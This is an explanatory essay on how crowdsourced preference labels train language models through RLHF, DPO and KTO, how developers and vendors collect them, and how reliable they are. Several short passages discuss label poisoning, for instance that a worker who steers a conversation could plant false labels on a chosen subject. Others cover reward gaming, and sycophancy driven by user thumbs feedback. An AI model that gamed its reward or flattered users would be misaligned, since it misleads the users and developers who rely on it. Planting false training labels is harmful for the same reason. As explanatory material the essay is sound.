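# Crowdsourced human preference data for training language models, and how it can be manipulated

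## What is human preference data, and what does a label do to a model?

Human preference data is a record of people's choices between a language model's answers. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train the model to give the kind of answer people choose, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People paid to give these labels are called annotators.

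The method exists because a good answer is easier to recognise than to specify. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did, and nobody knows how to write a formula for tact or helpfulness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of inferring the goal from comparisons to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the version in use today. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text.

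Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became famous with ChatGPT, and for a while in 2023 it was most of what people meant by "post-training", the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. It is now one of three parts of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions in a sensible format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Lambert says RLHF mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify, though developers have also used it to make models refuse harmful requests.

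People still do some of this work. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic names "preference selection" first among the jobs of the workers it engages through data work platforms. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, though that alone would not show that people gave the labels, since a model can also give them (AI feedback).

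### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert uses this prompt to show how two answers can differ in style. Answer A warmly acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator reads both and picks A.

This label covers only one prompt and two answers. To judge other answers, developers use labels like it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first had annotators write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.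 Then they copied the resulting model, removed its last layer, which normally chooses the next word, and trained the rest to output a score.

The annotator gave no score, however, only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, supplies the link between the two. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

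where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison the developer computes a loss,

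loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Say the reward model already scores A above B by 1. A label for A costs it 0.31, and a label for B costs it 1.31. The size of the adjustment follows the same pattern. It is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator did *not* make, so here a label for B pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard as a label for A. Surprising labels teach the most, whether they are surprising because the reward model was wrong or because the annotator was.

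If a hundred people compare A and B and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 1. The reward model therefore represents a split vote as a distance on a single scale, which requires a strong assumption about people. The formula gives the same result whether the other 27 were careless or simply like blunt advice.

Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers at a time instead of two and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them.

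The last step changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would go wrong. The reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy in pursuit of high scores will drift towards text where the scores mean little. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

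reward − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π(answer) is the policy's probability of giving this answer, π₀(answer) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty: without it, the policy can end up giving only a few high-reward answers.

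The choice of β matters more than it may seem. The policy that best satisfies this objective has a known form:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Imagine that A and B are the only possible answers, that the starting model gives them equally often, and that the reward gap is 1. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the warm answer 73% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With β at 0.25 it gives the warm answer 98% of the time. A taste that 27 people in a hundred did not share has become, for practical purposes, the model's only manner. (Real training only approximates this optimum, and real policies choose among far more than two answers.)

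This training changed InstructGPT a great deal. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of that gain came from the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning added to it. The effect of the preference stage is easier to isolate in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that ends with RLHF. That last stage alone raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

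### Training without a reward model, or without comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy can be rearranged to give the rewards in terms of the policy. The reward of an answer equals β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so this term cancels when one takes the difference between their rewards, as Bradley-Terry requires. The loss is the same as before, with these log ratios in place of the reward model's scores. Each label makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the push is stronger the more firmly the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round. DPO doesn't need to sample or score answers during training, so it takes less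 compute and is more stable than RLHF with a reward model. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it performed at least as well.

Much of the feedback people give rates a single answer, as when a user clicks thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which trains on such ratings. The method compares the log ratio that DPO uses, log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), with a reference point, z₀, which measures how far the policy has drifted overall. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the loss for a liked answer as λ × (1 − σ(β × (log ratio − z₀))). For a disliked answer, (log ratio − z₀) becomes (z₀ − log ratio). A thumbs-up therefore pushes the answer's log ratio above z₀ and a thumbs-down pushes it below, and either push fades once the ratio is well on the right side.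 The weight λ can differ between likes and dislikes, an idea borrowed from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected single ratings to be a weaker signal, which a larger volume of data might make up for. To their surprise, when they split comparisons into separate ratings, the method matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

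### Why one label reaches beyond its own example

Hardly any user will ever send the exact prompt from a labelled comparison, so labels are valuable mainly because the reward model generalises from them. The model uses the same parameters to score every answer to every prompt, so when the label for the warm answer changes those parameters, the scores of other answers change too. The scores of warm replies to anxious people presumably change most, but those of other answers that share some feature with answer A also change.

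Answer A was warmer than B, but it was also longer and its advice was more specific. A single label does not show which of these features made the annotator prefer it. If the reward model learns to favour length, it will also favour long answers on unrelated subjects such as tax law. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF. Only a large number of varied comparisons can separate such features, and only if the annotators do not themselves confuse length with quality.

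Decent evidence suggests that reward models can predict the preferences of people whose labels they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This shows that the models learned more than the habits of individual annotators, although all the annotators had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions.

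After that, people are largely uninvolved. The InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts with no human labels to train the policy. The reward model scored every answer the policy wrote to the second set. Kaufmann and colleagues see this division as a strength of the method, since a modest number of labelled examples can guide training on a much larger amount of unlabelled data. The training can even take place at a different company from the labelling. Chang and colleagues built Rufus-Air from public data and open components and commissioned no new human annotation, so any human judgement in its preference stage comes from people who were not working for them.

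Errors reach the policy in the same way. Training in effect searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model has learned something false, training will tend to find outputs that it wrongly rewards. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last of their eight stages because its reward was the most open to gaming, and they wanted to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. Poisoning, the deliberate planting of false data to change what a model learns, could for the same reason have an effect out of proportion to the number of labels involved.

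### The three kinds of crowd

The people behind the labels come from three sorts of places.

- Open task markets are crowdsourcing platforms, services that distribute small paid tasks to many remote workers, where more or less anyone who registers can take on work.
- Vendor-managed contractors are annotators whom a company recruits, and often trains and supervises, on a developer's behalf; the InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.
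- Unpaid users and voters give feedback in passing, by choosing between answers on public comparison sites or by clicking the thumbs under a chatbot's reply, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists among the signals used to teach its models and which, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), fed directly into the reward for an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

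## How do developers collect preference labels from crowds?

Collecting preference labels involves finding annotators, testing them, explaining what counts as a better answer, giving them answers to compare, paying them, checking their work and passing on the results. Developers have made very different choices at each step. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that the justifications for these choices in technical reports are often partial, implicit or absent.

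Between 2019 and 2022, four teams at OpenAI and Anthropic described in some detail how they collected labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, left most of the work to the vendor Scale AI. They sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale returned the number of the one an annotator picked. The resulting summarisers copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, yet annotators preferred their summaries to ones written by people. The team's explanation was that annotators could work quickly by mainly looking for copying, because copied text is easy to check, and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed in time.

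A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed to this failure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In response, they collected labels in large batches instead of continuously and dealt with the annotators directly. Ouyang and colleagues continued to supervise annotators closely for InstructGPT. For the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead supervised workers lightly and let them decide for themselves what was helpful.

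| Project | Annotators | Screening | Volume | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers working through Scale AI | Hidden test questions throughout | 5,000 choices for a style task, 60,000 for a summary task | Mostly one; five for 5% of items |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Recruits from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Paid training round, then a minimum for speed and agreement | 64,832 comparisons | Usually one |
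| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Four-part test | 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine answers to rank | Mostly one |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Spot checks of their writing | About 162,000 comparisons | One, the person holding the conversation |

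### Recruitment and screening

Anthropic first recruited US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdsourcing platform. It also tried the general and international workforce and thought their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Later it also hired workers on Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, which it found better encouraged high-quality conversations. The MTurk workers were much faster, however, and supplied about 80% of the data.

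Stiennon and colleagues put their recruits through a paid training round in which everyone labelled the same set of summaries. For some comparisons, recruits immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The InstructGPT test asked candidates to flag sensitive texts, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, then made a subjective choice. This kind of test selects people who already think like the researchers, as well as people who are careful.

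Anthropic judged its most prolific MTurk workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not screen for agreement, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic guessed that people who write well to a model are also good judges of its answers. It put the best on a list of "select" workers, whom it kept on for the rest of the project, and banned a few whose work was very poor.

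Twenty people each produced 4% of the data on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect it. The same is true of InstructGPT, where each of the 40 contractors would have produced 2.5% if the work were split evenly.

### Guidelines and the rating screen

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, and hired annotators because they had no time to make all the comparisons. They gave the annotators a list of qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. They set no exact rules for trading one quality against another and expected annotators to learn how to do this from practice and feedback.

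Coyne calls this role "extension": the annotator should choose as the designers would have. Coyne also describes two other roles. Annotators may supply evidence, because they know something the designers do not, such as a fact or what their community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, as a fair sample of the public might. Each role calls for different people. Agreement with the researchers is a sensible entry test for extension, but it makes little sense for a sample of the public, whose members have every right to disagree.

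Anthropic's labels seem closer to evidence of what workers themselves prefer, because it let them follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. It hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. It told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing broken web links.

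The instructions given to annotators can affect the model's behaviour. InstructGPT tended to hedge. Asked what would happen if a cannonball were fired straight at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say and listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their instructions to annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The researchers also changed the annotators' priorities between training and testing. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

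The design of the rating screen limits how much of a person's judgement the developer can record. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good annotators often used the scale differently from one another, and when most scores were a 7 or an 8, annotators could pass the quality filter with simple strategies. The researchers then asked annotators to pick the best of four options instead. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators read each summary and write down their interpretation of it before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. The annotators then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

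For InstructGPT, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The guidelines encouraged ties, but the team dropped tied pairs when it trained the reward model. Anthropic's crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a worker who found an answer somewhat better had the same influence as one who found it far better.

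### Who writes the prompt

About 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers who had tried OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. Annotators wrote the rest. They also wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal information.

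Using customers' prompts keeps the data close to real use, but annotators must guess what a stranger wanted without seeing where the answer would appear. The team asked them to do their best to infer the intention, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear or they lacked the expertise.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic had the same person write the messages and judge the answers, so workers didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. A worker wrote a message, saw two answers, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers made 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. For another 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful of the two. Because every chosen answer became part of the conversation,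 these exchanges tended to become more harmful, and Anthropic came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. It recommended that others let workers steer the conversation towards the better answer instead.

In Anthropic's setup, a single worker chose the subject, picked the winning answer and steered the rest of the conversation, while an InstructGPT annotator who received a customer's prompt only ranked the answers. Someone who wanted to plant false labels on a particular subject would have found this much easier at Anthropic, because they could bring the subject up themselves.

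### One opinion per comparison, and what it costs

In all four projects, only one person labelled most of the training comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice among three annotators matched the researchers' choices more often than a single label did, but they preferred to spend the money on labelling more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also give cost as their reason for using single labels. With one label per comparison, the developer has no second label to check it against and has to catch careless or dishonest choices some other way.

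Stiennon and colleagues paid an hourly wage, regardless of how many comparisons a person completed. Anthropic paid its MTurk workers per task, so they would have earned less per hour when a new version of the model took longer to reply. The workers pointed out the delay, and Anthropic raised the rate. Fewer than half of the InstructGPT annotators answered an anonymous survey, but 17 of the 19 who did agreed that the pay was fair.

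### Checking and delivery

Scale AI checked the annotators on Ziegler and colleagues' project with golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer. A small group of trusted annotators first learned the task and labeled many items, and the items on which several of them agreed became the golden questions. Scale then mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work, kept a running estimate of each person's reliability, and removed those who did badly.

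Continuous collection weakened this system in two ways. The golden questions used answers from the original model, so they looked less like the real tasks as training changed the model's output. Ziegler and colleagues also fed labels into training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have been trained on a poor annotator's choices by the time Scale identified that person.

The annotators could not stop training if they saw it going wrong. One night a programming error reversed the reward, so the model was trained to produce whatever annotators liked least. The guidelines had told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that the problem would have been prevented by a mechanism like the cord that lets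 any worker halt a Toyota production line.

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, which gave them time to review the labels before training on them. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare people's answers to the same items. Researchers discussed disagreements with annotators in a chat room, in office hours and occasionally on video calls. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the weakest. To check whether annotators' preferences were drifting, they included comparisons between a fixed model's summary and the original poster's in most batches, and found that the proportion of wins for each stayed roughly constant.

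### The vendor market in 2025 and 2026

Supervision like this works only if the researchers can get to know the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team at about 40 partly for that reason. OpenAI's projects can now include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). These contractors work on various projects, so the figure is not a count of preference labelers. Researchers cannot supervise 10,000 people this closely, and some of the checking has passed to contractors who review other contractors. Among other things, the reviewers look for colleagues who use AI to do the work, and they are told not to tell the people they review what made them suspicious.

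Two of the contractors Cox spoke to worked for Mercor, one of several vendors that now feature most prominently in accounts of this business. The Turkish news site bianet also names Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, and Scale AI, which runs Outlier. These vendors recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its answers. The shift to experts probably happened because models improved. A lay reader can often tell which of two emails is more polite, but not which of two contract clauses would hold up in court. Experts are better placed to supply evidence, in Coyne's sense, but they are less representative of the people who will use the model.

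Hiring has become more automated. Applicants sit a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and their speech, including pacing and filler words. Mercor, one vendor, claims to accept 1% to 2% of its talent pool, but that rate is weak evidence that the interview picks people who give good labels. Online, bianet found people with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got work. Demand is clearly strong, with bianet putting Mercor's annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

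Experts can lose this work as quickly as they get it. A communications specialist who worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory told bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. Her paid time fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks, and she spent much of the rest of those weeks refreshing the page in case a task appeared. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with a wider survey by Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covered 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The survey included many kinds of data work, so its wage figure may not apply to experts.

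### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the rating work, based on leaked guidelines, Slack channels and real prompts. Project Lily is an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read what ChatGPT users have written, sometimes whole conversations, and assess possible replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers generated by ChatGPT. Because the answers respond to the same prompt, their ratings in effect also record which ones the contractor prefers.

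InstructGPT's annotators did much the same job four years earlier, reading strangers' prompts, working out the intention and judging several answers to each. The priorities have since changed. One Project Lily guideline calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human.

The prompts come from ChatGPT users, who far outnumber the Playground's customers and disclose more about their lives. Some had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests, which in some cases includes where the user may live. OpenAI told Cox that it filters personal information out of conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

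### Workers who do not know the client

Many annotators do not know whose model they are training. Dias (2026) writes in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that vendors very commonly advertise projects under a nickname, with a brief description that does not name the final client, and that workers often have to sign nondisclosure agreements. In February 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, one of the largest data-work platforms.

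Several companies may stand between the worker and the developer. The Communications Workers of America describe the employers of US data workers as "complex webs of contractors". The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, a Dutch non-profit whose findings Dias reports, tried to map these connections and found at least 30 data-work platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18. The count covers all kinds of data work, such as collecting photographs, and doesn't show how many platforms handle preference labels. Vendors can depend heavily on one client. In one case a single technology company accounted for 48% of a vendor's profits, while the technology companies spread their contracts among several vendors and could shop around.

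OpenAI disclosed more when its projects were smaller. Two of its papers, Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., named their vendors, printed parts of their guidelines, and reported the nationality, age and education of the annotators who answered a survey. Stiennon et al. also released its comparisons publicly. Big technology companies now usually do not disclose which data-work companies they use to train their models, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, as cited by Dias. They do confirm that people are involved. Anthropic, for example, told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. To judge the labels, an outsider would also need to know who the annotators are, how a vendor chose them, and how many people looked at each item.

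A developer that buys labels from a vendor may not know how many answers the vendor paid for. Ziegler and colleagues reported only the labels they used. Scale AI had also paid for answers to golden questions and for work it later threw away because the annotator proved unreliable. In a short project, these extra answers could easily outnumber the labels the customer received, and Scale did not show its customers any of those details.

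## How reliable are honest labels?

Scale AI threw away work from annotators it considered unreliable, which assumes that a comparison has a right answer. Sometimes it does. If one of two answers gets the population of China wrong, an annotator who picks it as the more accurate has made a mistake. But the 27 people in a hundred who prefer blunt advice to warm advice haven't obviously made a mistake. One has to decide what labels should record before asking how often honest annotators are wrong.

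### What a correct label would be

The answer differs across the three roles that Coyne distinguishes (extension, evidence and authority). Under extension, a label is correct when it matches what the developer would have chosen. The developer needs no further reason to overrule an annotator, and can treat disagreement as noise and take the majority choice. A company that wanted a warm assistant would count the 27 as errors.

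Annotators' labels are evidence of different things depending on the question. Agreement between knowledgeable annotators on a question of fact is a good sign that the label is correct. If the question is what a community prefers, the developer is trying to estimate how preferences are split. When 73% prefer a warm response and 27% prefer the alternative, recording only "warm" loses most of the answer.

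If annotators have authority, a label is more like a vote, and the 27 were outvoted rather than wrong. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. A group might, if the developer chose its members at random or to represent the population, and accepted that their decisions would count. None of the four projects described above recruited people this way. Majority voting can also under-represent some social groups, according to earlier research reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). This is a serious fault if labels are votes, but it doesn't matter if the aim is to copy the developer's taste.

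Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence, but finds inconsistencies in both. OpenAI tested candidate labellers for agreement with its researchers, but also asked which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which suggests it hoped to learn something from them. Anthropic left workers to their own judgement, but discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which mixed its judgement with theirs.

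### How often people agree

Most dataset papers leave this question open and report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer.

| Project | People compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers, four options | About 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and annotator, four options | 38% for positive sentiment, 46% for summaries |
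| OpenAI's 2020 summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
| OpenAI's 2020 summaries | Researcher and annotator | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who labelled training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators hired without screening | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% |

Random guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Expertise in the task doesn't remove the disagreement. On the 2020 summaries, annotators agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Screening apparently doesn't remove it either, since the InstructGPT annotators who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with one another slightly more than those who had passed it. Ziegler and colleagues say their comparisons have no unambiguous right answer,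 especially when the options are similar, as they often are when one model wrote them all.

Newer figures are similar. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its own annotators on 300 samples, compared with a usual range of 60% to 75%. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

Very different datasets can produce an agreement rate of 73%. If every comparison has a more popular answer and each person picks it with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is 84%. Two people would also agree 73% of the time if everybody gave the same answer on 46% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, since they would agree on half of the rest by chance. A perfect reward model would predict 84% of new labels in the first case but only 73% in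 the second. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the labels from annotators whose data they had trained on, which is well below the best possible result in the first case and close to it in the second. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case applies.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. They disagreed with their own earlier choices about as often as OpenAI's annotators disagreed with each other, though the comparison is loose because the sample is small and the task is different. Stable differences in taste can't explain why people changed their own answers. Since slight preferences were less consistent, Anthropic's decision to discard the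 weakest ones looks sensible.

### Where honest errors come from

Some annotators cut corners to earn more, and some may exaggerate on purpose. But annotators who do their best also make mistakes, often predictable ones.

Tiredness may make honest labels less reliable. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined over long sessions of preference labelling, and declined less with the rating method it proposes. This is weak evidence, because the study had only five annotators per method and its author was testing their own method. Speed is also a poor guide to carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged 60 pairs of stories each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The researchers kept the labels of one very fast annotator, an English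 major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing those labels would have made little difference to the results. Hurrying probably does more harm by changing what people look for. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators, for example, checked summaries for copied text because this was quick.

People also tend to favour longer answers. For the 2020 summaries, OpenAI had annotators improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people which version was better. They chose the improved version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. The larger reward model showed the same bias much more strongly, choosing the improved version 82.8% of the time overall and 62.6% of the time when it was shorter. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people are also more likely to prefer an answer that matches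 the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

Unclear guidelines cause disagreement between people who might otherwise agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% and 66.53% of the time when asked separately about helpfulness and safety. Anyone giving an overall preference has to decide how much help makes up for how much harm, and people presumably draw that line in different places. Coyne conjectures that vague instructions may also partly explain low agreement rates. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the public.

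Better instructions seem to help in translation, a neighbouring field. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a rating task with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a colour-coded scale. Annotators disagreed less with each other and with themselves, but because the task combined all three changes, it's hard to tell which of them helped.

Finally, people may make up an opinion on the spot. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this with a method from psychology. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, this page showed the answer they had *rejected*. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant praised a rejected answer, which included the claim that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

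This result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page showed only one answer, and people can have a good reason for choosing one of two unfamiliar paragraphs but later forget which one they chose. The more important finding may be that participants in the same experiment agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's public dataset only 56.1% of the time, not far above guessing.

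### Testing whether a preference exists

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many annotation responses record no preference at all. They sort responses into four kinds:

- non-attitudes, where a person has no opinion but answers because the task demands it;
- constructed preferences, which a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out;
- measurement artefacts, such as ratings from someone who misread the task;
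- genuine preferences.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers.

One response can't show which kind it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying the time, the wording or the order of the options, none of which should matter, and seeing whether the response changes. They also suggest checking whether a person answers consistently across items about the same value. They applied the time and wording tests to two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of roughly 0 to 100, so neither test used comparisons between two answers. Someone whose scores vary might still reliably say which of two answers is better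 when shown both.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure may overstate the problem, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers and the rest might have deserved different scores. The researchers also say that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This is much higher than 20%, probably because it reflects a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, of which 55% were inconsistent.

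The best evidence is therefore the 44 cases in which a person rated the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions are of limited use because the coders based their decisions partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so a reply to a greeting was bound to be classified as a non-attitude.

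The wording test used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. A researcher judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, but an annotator's two ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but annotators rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points 7.9% of the time.

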